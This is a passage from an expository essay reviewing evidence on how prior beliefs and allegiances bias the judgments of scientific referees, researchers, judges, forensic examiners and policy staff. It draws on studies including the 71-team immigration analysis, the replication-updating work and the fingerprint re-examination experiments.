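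Trust can also reasonably depend on who reports a result. Eidels imagines two scientists, Alex, who has long supported theory A, and Bea, who has long supported theory B. Both publish results that favour A, and he asks whether Bea's should count for more. He leaves the question open, but extending the worked example suggests that they should. Suppose unsound studies produce the result their author wanted four times in five. A reader with no opinion on the theories should then put the chance that Bea's study is sound at 85 per cent and Alex's at 59 per cent, even if their methods look equally good on paper.

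Rating a described procedure is a different task. In the example, the 70 per cent is the reviewer's opinion of the methods, which is the same whatever the study finds. The result can make it likely that something went wrong in the study, such as a mistake in the data or an unlucky sample, but it doesn't change the design. The defence therefore does little to justify the Norwegian researchers who rated the design of the refugee trial higher when they read that it had made people more liberal.

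A defender could reply that no methods section describes everything. "We assigned participants at random" may describe a careless procedure, and a strange result makes carelessness more likely. A referee who gives one mark for methods may be including a guess about what the paper leaves out. Koehler found a smaller agreement effect on specific questions, which fits this reply. Masnick and Zimmerman's experiment fits it less well. Some of their participants read an explanation of the findings, which changed how obvious and interesting the findings seemed to them but not how they rated the methodology. If people had marked the methodology down only because the result seemed implausible, a good explanation might have raised their ratings. However, the explanations may not have been persuasive enough to change anyone's beliefs about the result.

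The defence fails most clearly for plain errors. Mahoney's misprint was equally wrong whatever the data showed, so his referees had no reason to treat it as less of an error when they liked the results. The same is true of the five mistakes hidden in the antibiotic trial, though a preference for positive results probably explains more of the difference there. The defence could apply to these findings only if the referees were right to look harder for errors in one version than in the other.

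### Searching harder for faults

Kelly distinguishes closer scrutiny from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that if a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores that evidence. Kelly considers this plainly unreasonable and explains why with an argument from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A person may be justified today in thinking that any future counterevidence would be misleading. But when the counterevidence arrives, it may remove their justification for the belief, and with it their justification for ignoring the evidence. Kelly notes that people in polarisation experiments don't usually behave like dogmatists. They pay more attention to evidence against their beliefs, and they are better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion it supports.

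Giving extra scrutiny to studies whose results contradict what the reader believes can be a good use of limited time. In the worked example, such a study has a 54 per cent chance of being unsound, compared with 21 per cent for a study whose result fits the reader's beliefs, so a search for faults is more likely to succeed. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?*, argues that reasonable people can polarise in predictable ways because they look for flaws in different places.

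But a reader who checks some studies less carefully than others should take that into account when they find no faults. Suppose every unsound study contains a fault that a careful reader would find 80 per cent of the time and a casual reader 30 per cent of the time, and that sound studies contain none. If a reviewer skims a study whose result they agree with and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is sound rises only from 79 to 85 per cent. After a careful search, it would rise to 95 per cent. A reviewer who skims the paper and then writes that it has no serious faults is claiming 95 per cent confidence when only 85 per cent is justified. If Koehler was right about how scientists read studies they agree with, they often make this mistake.

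### What a referee owes the reader

Someone who reads a paper for their own benefit only needs accurate beliefs, and may combine the methods, the result and everything else they know in whatever way produces them. A referee writes for an editor, and indirectly for the journal's readers, who have beliefs of their own. If the referee's rating already includes a prior belief that the editor shares, the editor is likely to count that belief again. An editor who is 90 per cent sure of the hypothesis and accepts the referee's figure of 46 per cent will end at 81 per cent, the same as the reviewer who counted the belief twice, even though neither the editor nor the referee made a mistake individually.

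Rejecting such papers also deprives readers of the evidence they most need. In the worked example, a confirming result should raise confidence by 7 points, while a contrary one should lower it by 18. If referees reject many contrary studies, later researchers will see a literature that mostly agrees with the field, and will feel justified in holding even stronger prior beliefs when they review papers themselves.

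A referee who finds a result surprising should tell the editor, who may not know that it conflicts with, for example, 30 earlier experiments. The referee can rate the methods as they would have before seeing the results, and separately explain what evidence makes the result surprising. Results-blind review enforces the first step by withholding the results. If surprise leads the referee to suspect a particular fault, they can ask for the data or randomisation records that would reveal it. They should also check the arithmetic just as carefully in papers they like, because an editor who receives a favourable report will assume that someone has checked it.

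## What working researchers do with data, replications and replies

A referee sees a study only after its authors have decided how to analyse the data. Those decisions can change the result, and researchers' opinions may influence them. Researchers normally make these decisions in private, but in one large experiment many teams stated their views on the subject and then analysed the same data.

### One question and 71 teams

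In 2018 the sociologist Nate Breznau and his colleagues Rinke and Wuttke invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. In total, 158 researchers in 71 teams finished the task. Before analysing anything, each researcher rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether immigration laws should be tougher (0) or more relaxed (6). Every team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it in whatever way seemed best, using the same surveys and immigration figures. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

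Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, returned to these results to see whether the estimates followed the researchers' views. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if any member had answered 1 or 2. Each estimate in the table is the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point:

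| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Average score from blind referees (standardised) | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

After adjustment for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, pro-immigration teams' estimates of the change in public support for the same rise in immigration were 8.5 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 3.1 points. This gap is about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Among estimates by anti-immigration teams, 11.9 per cent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent for pro-immigration teams.

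The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Without adjustment it is only 0.033, and adjusting for discipline accounts for nearly all of the increase. That adjustment is reasonable, because sociologists and political scientists learn different methods and may also hold different opinions about immigration, but the result is less secure for depending so heavily on it. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis, and the researchers' views had a statistically significant effect in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10. All the versions use the same 71 teams, so they can't show whether other researchers would behave the same way.

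Another weakness is that only nine teams were anti-immigration, but Borjas and Breznau reached the same conclusion when they compared the 31 pro-immigration teams with all the others. Some researchers may also have hidden unpopular opinions from the organisers, which would blur the difference between the groups. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory because the original experiment wasn't designed to test this question.

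### Five choices that shaped the answer

The organisers had recorded 103 kinds of decision that the teams made. Borjas and Breznau found that much of the gap came from combinations of five of them:

- whether to merge people's answers about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number arriving each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
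- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

A competent researcher could defend either option in each case. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations the teams used. Anti-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with lower averages. These averages differed by 0.058 between the camps, which is 68 per cent of the full gap of 0.085. With a different measure of the teams' views, the five choices accounted for 54 per cent of the gap.

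These percentages probably make the explanation look stronger than it is. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages consist entirely of the estimates they are supposed to explain. Borjas and Breznau also singled out the five decisions after seeing which ones accounted for the variation. Still, the teams' views could probably have affected the estimates only through the analysis, because everyone had the same data.

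Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke had read the experiment differently in 2022, concluding that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance". Their preferred analysis compared teams with different views while holding many features of their statistical models constant. If opinions affect the estimates by affecting the choice of model, this removes the effect they were looking for, like testing whether smoking shortens lives after adjusting for lung disease. Breznau, who led the original project, now agrees that this analysis could not answer the question.

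The teams' starting opinions were about what immigration policy should be, not whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Borjas and Breznau's main results hardly changed when they also accounted for how strongly the teams had believed the hypothesis beforehand. The pattern therefore looks more like motivated reasoning than confirmation bias without a motive. But nobody recorded which analyses the teams tried and abandoned, so it isn't clear that they steered towards an answer deliberately. Borjas and Breznau suggest that people may simply stop looking once the data seem to support a story they like.

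### What the teams' peers noticed

Four or five other participants reviewed each team's design without knowing who had written it. They read a description of the model and variables but not the results. On average, they scored designs from both committed camps lower than those from the moderates, and the differences remained after adjustment for skill, experience and discipline.

Borjas and Breznau think the reviewers recognised that unusual designs might produce extreme results. If so, people can notice some effects of a colleague's bias from the methods alone. However, pro-immigration teams received the lowest scores, even though anti-immigration teams' estimates were about twice as far from the moderates' after adjustment. The reviewers may have been rewarding conventional designs, which tended to repeat the null result that every team had started from. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that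 a conventional design is not necessarily closer to the truth.

This experiment is about how researchers produce findings, but it also makes the referee's job look harder. A referee normally receives one analysis, but in this experiment 57 others were in use. Even a referee who ignores the result and finds every choice acceptable cannot tell from the paper whether other acceptable choices would have reversed it. Asking for alternative analyses would help more than looking for a mistake, since there may be none. Borjas and Breznau expect AI to make it much easier for a motivated researcher to search through designs for a welcome result, though they think a future system might also be trained to detect such bias.

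### Psychologists before and after a replication

Scientists who start with a bias may still correct it when better evidence arrives. In a doctoral thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) tested this on 1,096 psychologists, using real studies that large groups of laboratories were about to repeat. One of the original studies, with 180 participants, had found that Americans expected a rich person to live further north than a poor person in an imaginary city, while people in Hong Kong expected the opposite. The replicators planned to test about 2,350 people.

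Each psychologist read summaries of up to three original studies, guessed the true size of each effect and gave the probability that it was more than trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and answered again. McDiarmid used their first answers to calculate what their second answers should be under Bayes' rule if they fully trusted the replication. For example, a psychologist might guess that an effect is 0.25 standard deviations and be 85 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1, the threshold for a trivial effect. If a large replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, that probability should fall to 27 per cent.

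| Average probability that the effect was real | Before | After | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. They moved about 60 per cent as far as Bayes' rule required when the replication counted against the effect, and only about 40 per cent as far when it supported the effect. Confirmation bias should produce the opposite pattern, because on average these psychologists already thought the effects were probably real. They seem to have been cautious about new evidence of either kind. Some may also have been reluctant to give a probability as high as 97 per cent.

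McDiarmid looked for motivated reasoning in several ways and found little. About half the psychologists rated the replication's methods before learning the results. If they were protecting their beliefs, those who had been most confident in an effect should have become more critical of the methods after a failed replication. There was a slight tendency in that direction, but it was no longer significant after accounting for the earlier ratings. Mahoney's referees, by contrast, gave identical methods much lower marks when the results were unwelcome. Thinking about the methods in advance may have protected the psychologists from this bias, but the three-level rating scale might also have hidden a small change.

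Among psychologists who had been equally confident in an effect before it failed to replicate, each additional point of personal investment on a five-point scale went with about two percentage points more confidence afterward. However, the thesis's coefficients imply that most answers on that scale were close together, so few participants can have cared strongly about the studies they read. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about how scientists react when their own discoveries fail to replicate.

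Psychologists who thought they knew more than their colleagues about confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did not update their beliefs any better. Psychologists who scored higher for intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, updated slightly more.

Some of the shortfall may have been reasonable, because the Bayesian calculation treats the replication as a perfect test of the original effect. A psychologist might think that running the study in another country or on a computer screen had mattered. McDiarmid therefore looked separately at cases in which participants rated the replication's quality as highly as possible and saw only minor differences from the original. Their confidence fell to 17 per cent when Bayes' rule gave 4 per cent, and rose to 83 per cent when it gave 98. Even these participants changed their confidence too little. However, they rated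 the replication after seeing its results, so those who already accepted a result may have rated the study more generously.

The thesis also reports that psychologists changed their minds somewhat more than they had predicted. The analysis in the published article differs slightly, and UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021) says it shows that psychologists predicted their own changes well. In both analyses, they were at least roughly as open to the real results as they had said they would be when the results were hypothetical.

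### How researchers add up several studies

People can underreact to evidence even when they have no opinion to defend. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) asked psychology researchers to imagine an unnamed theory with a 50 per cent chance of being true. Four new experiments had tested the theory, and anywhere from none to all four had found a significant effect. In the second and larger of their two surveys, which 1,334 researchers answered in 2022, each experiment had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.

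| Significant results out of four | Researchers' average belief | Bayes' rule | Average of 50% and the share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 97% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | over 99% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 71% | over 99% | 75% |

Two successes out of four are strong evidence for the theory, because a true theory would often fail half of these tests and a false one would rarely pass two. Only about 2 per cent of the researchers gave answers that clearly fitted Bayes' rule, while 22 per cent clearly fitted the rule in the last column, which averages the starting belief with the share of successful experiments. These figures mostly show researchers underestimating the evidence for a theory, although the abstract describes them as overestimating it when some results are significant.

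Participants may have suspected that the imaginary researchers had tried several analyses until one gave a significant result. Those who said they had considered this possibility believed the theory less. But even if false alarms occurred 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, two successes out of four should raise belief to 71 per cent and four should raise it to 97, so that much suspicion can't explain the averages. The survey's response rate was only 6.8 per cent. The example was also very abstract, and researchers might reason better about a subject they know.

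The averaging rule would also preserve disagreements between scientists. Suppose one is 90 per cent confident in a theory and another is 10 per cent confident, and both read four successful experiments. Under Bayes' rule, both should end above 99 per cent. If they average, they end at 95 and 55 per cent, even though neither has treated the evidence unfairly. Averaging could also explain much of the shortfall among McDiarmid's psychologists.

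Where a correction appears also affects how much people believe it. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, told 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science about a real study of Americans' views on inequality, then about a later study that challenged it. Participants' confidence in the original fell by 21 points if they were told the challenge appeared in the same prestigious journal, but by only 9 if it appeared in a lower-ranked one. This may be rational, since a journal's standing is some guide to quality. After participants read how both studies were done, their confidence fell by another 11 to 14 points, and the journal made no significant difference to this second drop.

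People who consider themselves experts may be slower to change their beliefs. In Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz's *Time for an Update*, 297 members of the public judged psychological hypotheses before and after seeing a mixed set of invented results, and those who claimed more expertise on a topic changed their beliefs less. Real expertise may justify firmer beliefs, but these participants had only rated their own, and the researchers had deliberately chosen hypotheses they believed nobody had studied.

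### When a reviewer learns of a mistake

At many computer science conferences, authors can send reviewers a rebuttal before the final decision. Reviewers seldom change their scores much afterwards. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) report in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* that about 10 per cent of reviews changed score at one leading AI conference in 2016, and 13 per cent at a language-processing conference in 2018. Authors often suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate, but the rebuttals may also have been weak, or the reviewers may not have paid attention to them. At the 2016 conference, reviewers took part in the discussion after the rebuttal for only about a third of the reviews.

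Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial to isolate anchoring. They recruited 108 people who had or were studying for a doctorate in computing, and gave them an invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products online. The main result appeared in an animated chart. Half the participants saw the full animation, while the other half saw only the first frame, in which the tool barely improved on the baseline, from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The working chart showed an improvement to 2.63, and they could then revise their reviews.

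After a real rebuttal, reviewers who correct a score may reasonably still penalise the authors for a mistake or a poor explanation. Because of the deception, the authors here were not to blame, so the revised scores should have matched those of people who had seen the right chart from the start.

| Average score | First review, broken chart | Revised review | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
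| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring. The revised group closed the gap completely on the evidence score, which the chart affected most directly. It closed about three quarters of the gap on the overall score, even though only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score.

The trial was too small to rule out anchoring, particularly in overall scores. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a random reviewer from the group with the working chart would give a higher score than one from the other group, where 50 per cent means no difference. For the overall score, the chance was 59 per cent before revision and 50 per cent afterwards. But the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40 to 61 per cent, which includes the 59 per cent that would have remained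 if nobody had changed their score. For the evidence score, where the correction mattered most, the interval excludes the original difference, so these reviewers did respond to the correction.

The correction was also unusually easy for participants to accept, because the new evidence was unambiguous, no one had to concede an argument, and probably few of them had strong feelings about product descriptions. A reviewer who has called a method worthless in front of colleagues would be in a more awkward position when the author replies.

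### When reviewers see other people's scores

Experts will also change their scores without new evidence about the work. *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in a real competition for small research awards. The experimenters recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to review 47 proposals for using computation to solve health problems. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores that the experimenters had invented and attributed to other reviewers. The invented scores were all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own, and no reasons were given for them.

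Reviewers changed their score in 47 per cent of these reviews, nearly always towards the invented scores and usually by a single point. In 30 control reviews, reviewers could also reconsider but saw no other scores, and none changed their own. Teplitskiy and colleagues based the awards on the original scores, so the deception did not affect who won.

It isn't obvious whether 47 per cent is too many or too few. When several independent experts all disagree with a reviewer, the reviewer normally has good reason to reconsider, and Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that reviewers should almost always have changed their assessments at least a little. But a mistaken majority can also change the mind of a reviewer who was right.

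The most cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores considerably less often than the rest, and women changed theirs more often than men, especially when few of their fellow reviewers were women. These differences remained after adjustment for seniority and self-reported confidence. Discussion would therefore give extra weight to the first opinions of highly cited reviewers, whether or not those opinions were better.

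### First opinions and later evidence

The experts who changed their minds most appropriately had received a specific new fact, such as the result of a large replication or a corrected chart. General efforts to improve reviewing seem to achieve less. Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments and found that interventions often changed how reviewers behaved but had little effect on their central judgments, which depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew.

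Mahoney's referees and Koehler's scientists never received a reply from the author, so their ratings show how experts judge a study at first reading. An agreement effect might shrink if someone then pointed out that a criticism was mistaken, but the two experiments on revised scores can't show by how much, because neither measured what reviewers believed about the subject beforehand. A reply can also address only the criticisms a reviewer has stated. It can answer the objection that a sample was too small, but not a general impression that the study was poor, and it is unlikely to make reviewers look for faults they overlooked in a paper they liked. In the team experiment, even a perfect reply about one analysis would not have revealed the other analyses.

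The psychologists in McDiarmid's study received the replication results at least a year after their first judgment, while an editor usually has to decide long before anyone repeats the study. Very low scores, which a contrary result is likely to attract, are also the hardest to change. In the medical school experiment, reviewers lowered very high scores 64 per cent of the time after seeing worse ones, but raised very low scores only 24 per cent of the time after seeing better ones.

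## Court judges, forensic examiners and policy staff

Court judges, forensic examiners and civil servants, like scientists, have to set their own opinions aside when they assess evidence. Researchers have tested all three groups on tasks from their own work. The judges did much better than the others, and the comparison gives some idea of when professional training protects against bias.

### Two ambiguous laws

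The best evidence that training can protect judgment comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* They gave two invented court cases to 253 American state court judges, more than 200 lawyers, at least 250 law students and 800 members of the public. Each case depended on the meaning of an ambiguous phrase in a law. The researchers varied one fact that was irrelevant to the phrase's meaning but likely to stir political feelings.

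In the littering case, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a wildlife reserve near the Mexican border, where the law banned depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the group were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. In the disclosure case, a police officer had leaked confidential information without knowing that it was a crime. The officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to the other side of the abortion dispute. Depending on the version, the centre either gave out information on abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

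Participants then answered four questions about their values, such as whether wealth should be more equal. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77 per cent found that the aid workers had broken the law, and 41 per cent found that the construction workers had. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52 per cent found against the aid workers and 74 per cent against the construction workers.

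The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values:

| | Littering case | Disclosure case | Average, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 ± 14 |
| Court judges | −6 | −5 | −5 ± 12 |

The court judges showed no sign of political bias, and the gap between them and the public is very unlikely to be due to chance. A small bias remains possible. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their results are 20 times as likely if court judges' values have no effect on their verdicts as if they shift verdicts by 10 points, but only about three times as likely as if the shift is 5 points. The evidence on lawyers is weaker, because their margin of error includes an effect as large as the one estimated for students. It also isn't clear how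 much the protection grows after law school, because the 17-point difference between students and court judges has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The littering case is the better test of whether politics affected lawyers' judgments. Between 25 and 40 per cent of them found a violation in that case. In the disclosure case, more than 80 per cent did, whatever their values and whichever version they read, so politics could have made little difference.

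Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to recognise what kind of case it is and which facts matter. An experienced lawyer might notice at once that the containers were useful property, and pay little attention to who had left them there. Kahan and colleagues don't think that court judges are simply better at reasoning, because in earlier research, people who were good at careful analysis were more politically divided than others on subjects like climate change.

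If this explanation is right, the habit should work only on the kind of question people have trained on. To test this, the researchers also asked everyone to rate risks such as global warming and legalising marijuana. Court judges and lawyers split sharply according to their values, as the public did.

This part of the theory is less secure. Rating a risk means reporting an opinion one already has, whereas in the court cases people had to apply a rule to new facts. A court judge with political opinions about climate change might still assess a new climate study fairly, but nobody tested this by giving the court judges such a study.

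An older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, gave court judges research on whether the death penalty deters murder, the subject Lord and colleagues had used with students in 1979. Court judges' opinions did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, although law students' opinions did. But in both groups, opinions were related to whether people treated the research as decisive when ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that such a ruling properly involves moral values, and that the court judges may have known of other evidence. Both points are fair, but Koehler found something similar among scientists, whose beliefs affected their broad judgments of a study more than their answers to narrow questions.

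The design also can't detect a bias that all court judges share, because it measures only differences between people with opposing values. In another experiment that Kahan and colleagues discuss, court judges were more willing to accept a medical marijuana defence from a married accountant than from an unemployed man on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. The court judges' politics made no difference. The court judges may have been sympathetic to the accountant, but the law required a serious condition, and he had bone cancer while the other man had occasional mild seizures.

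### Experts hired by one side

Some American states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end if they seem too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence each hire psychologists or psychiatrists, who often score the offender on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The evaluator rates how well each of 20 descriptions fits the offender, for a total between 0 and 40. According to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, prosecution experts in real cases gave an average of about 24, and defence experts gave the same offenders an average of about 18.

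Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. To test whether working for one side also changes an expert's judgment, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to sides at random. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training on two risk scales, the PCL-R and the Static-99R, to experts who would later score case files for $100 each. Three weeks later, 108 experts returned and met for 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three main files, and only four people guessed that the job was not real.

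On each file, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, about the same as the difference in methods ratings among Mahoney's referees. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* points out that not every expert was biased. But neither experience nor attitudes towards sex offenders explained the differences in scores.

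The three-point gap is half the gap in real cases. Lawyers' choice of experts may account for the rest, but experts in real cases also spend more time with the lawyers and may hope to be hired again.

This bias differs from the one Mahoney and Koehler studied. The experts had no earlier opinion of the offenders, and they earned the same fee whatever score they gave. The lawyer's talk could have given them an expectation about the offenders, a wish to help his side, or both.

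The evaluator's side mattered less on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgment. A campaign group's blog post, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), reports that the difference between sides was statistically significant for only one of four files. However, a strict scoring rule may just move the bias to a later step. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators in which those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a Static-99R score that made the risk sound as low as possible.

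Experiments on a related task, assessing whether a witness is credible, have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) recounts that one team produced a bias by sending participants letters from the prosecution or the defence, but another team using the same letters found none. In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each believed they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, average credibility ratings were about 20 in the defence group, 27 in the alleged victim's group and 28 in the court group. This difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060).

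Participants also listed the evidence they found most compelling, and those working for the defence chose more evidence against the witness than those working for the victim (*p* = 0.047 for the overall effect of the hiring side). Otzipka and Volbert conclude that the hiring side affected the choice of evidence but not the ratings. However, the two results are almost equally strong, so there is little reason to treat the measures differently. The letters also set out each side's arguments, so participants may have found the arguments persuasive without feeling loyal to the side that made them.

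Half the participants used a grid to compare each piece of evidence with three rival explanations, a method developed for intelligence analysts. Using the grid made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence.

### Fingerprints seen a second time

Experts can also be misled when they aren't working for either side. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched an innocent man's fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings, and other examiners confirmed the match. The psychologist Itiel Dror wanted to know whether background information could change an examiner's decision. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts that David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain it could not and urged Dror not to waste his time.

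*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed to take part in a secret test at some point during the following year. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and told them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Each pair actually came from a real case in which that same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier.

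Three of the examiners now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Only one repeated the original decision. Two other experienced examiners, who saw all five pairs without any background story, confirmed that every pair matched.

Four of the five examiners contradicted their earlier decisions, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28 to over 99 per cent. Dror and colleagues argue that the result would matter even if the problem were rare. If they had tested 45 more examiners and none had changed their minds, 8 per cent of all 50 would still have contradicted themselves in work that can send people to prison. But the experiment had no control group of examiners who saw their old prints again without a story, so nobody knows how many would have changed their decisions anyway.

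The story was also strong evidence in itself, because by Bayes' rule an examiner who believes that the FBI has admitted a mistake has an excellent reason to think that the prints don't match. The examiners went wrong by presenting that conclusion as something they had found in the prints. A court that already knew about the FBI's admission would then count it twice, like the editor who relies on a referee with the same prior belief.

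*Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found a milder effect in a later experiment. Examiners who heard another expert's conclusions before checking a set of prints were more reluctant to declare a match than examiners who had heard nothing. They also made fewer definite decisions and fewer mistakes. Background information influenced lay people more strongly, so expertise gave some protection.

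The clarity of the prints probably matters too. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, students were more likely to see a match in ambiguous prints when they were given emotional background information, but the information had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't.

### Aid staff and the minimum wage

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), which both have an explicit mission to base decisions on evidence. According to the World Bank, the sample was 4,724 of its own staff and 1,148 from DFID. Everyone received the same figures, but some were asked whether a skin cream was effective against a rash, and others whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty.

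Kahan and other colleagues had earlier used the skin cream problem to study the American public. People get it wrong if they compare totals instead of rates. Suppose 150 of 200 patients who used the cream recovered, compared with 50 of 60 who didn't. Three times as many users as non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 75 per cent for users and 83 per cent for non-users, so the cream seems to do harm.

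IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* reports that staff read figures well when they were about skin cream, but much less accurately when they were about the minimum wage. The staff evidently had the necessary skill but did not always use it on a political question. The lower accuracy could simply mean that a wage policy is harder to think about than a skin cream, but Banuri and colleagues report that ideology drove the errors, which is evidence of confirmation bias.

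As with ratings of how convincing a study is, staff could reasonably draw on what they already knew if the question was not clearly limited to the figures shown. Prior knowledge would not excuse misreading what the figures implied.

In his slides for a talk, *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016), Dercon, who was DFID's chief economist, says the results mean only that it is hard to use evidence well, not that the organisations are biased. In a further experiment, staff discussed problems with one another, which Banuri and colleagues think may reduce some of the biases they found. Discussion would presumably help less with confirmation bias if the participants shared the same politics.

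### When training protects

All these professionals were working within their own fields, so knowing the subject is not enough to prevent bias. The forensic psychologists had even taken a course on the two scales a few weeks earlier. Experience doesn't reliably make scoring more consistent either. Palo Alto University describes a comparison in which licensed clinicians' PCL-R scores varied more than those of trained graduate students, although the clinicians' scores predicted violence better.

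Training may have to give people practice at resisting a specific bias, as well as teach them the subject. Lawyers learn early that the same rule applies to people they like and people they don't, and rules of evidence keep out information that might turn a jury against someone because of their character or religion. In the littering case, court judges had to ignore the kind of fact they had spent their careers learning to ignore. An economist at an aid agency has had plenty of practice at analysing data, but perhaps much less at noticing when they have accepted an answer too easily because they like it.

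Clear rules seem to help. The best evidence is that the effect was smaller on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R, even though the same experts scored the same files on both. In Germany, experts must rule out every other explanation before they call a witness credible. Otzipka and Volbert scored participants' chosen evidence from −1 (all against the witness) to 1 (all in favour), and the group averages ranged from −0.66 to −0.94. Even participants working for the alleged victim mostly chose evidence against the witness, and they differed from the defence side by only 0.19. The rule may therefore have influenced participants more than which side hired them. However, it pushed everyone in the same direction, so their judgments could be consistent and still wrong.

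In a summary for the National Science Foundation, Murrie's team worry that if experts are biased even on structured scales, they may be more biased on tasks with fewer rules. Most referees' reports have far fewer rules than either scale.

It also matters whether the expert is working for someone. Kahan and colleagues asked their lawyers to imagine that they were court judges, who have no client to please. The lawyers may have done better than the forensic psychologists for that reason, not because legal training is superior. In a fairer comparison, researchers would tell some lawyers that they represented the aid workers before asking them how the court should rule.

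Feedback on errors is a plausible fourth condition, but none of these experiments varied it. Kahan and colleagues' account depends on it, since they think experts develop good intuitions by reviewing their successes and failures. Trial judges must give reasons for their decisions, which higher courts can overturn. But a psychologist who helps keep an offender confined never finds out whether that person would have offended again, and the FBI's mistake was discovered only because of exceptional circumstances.

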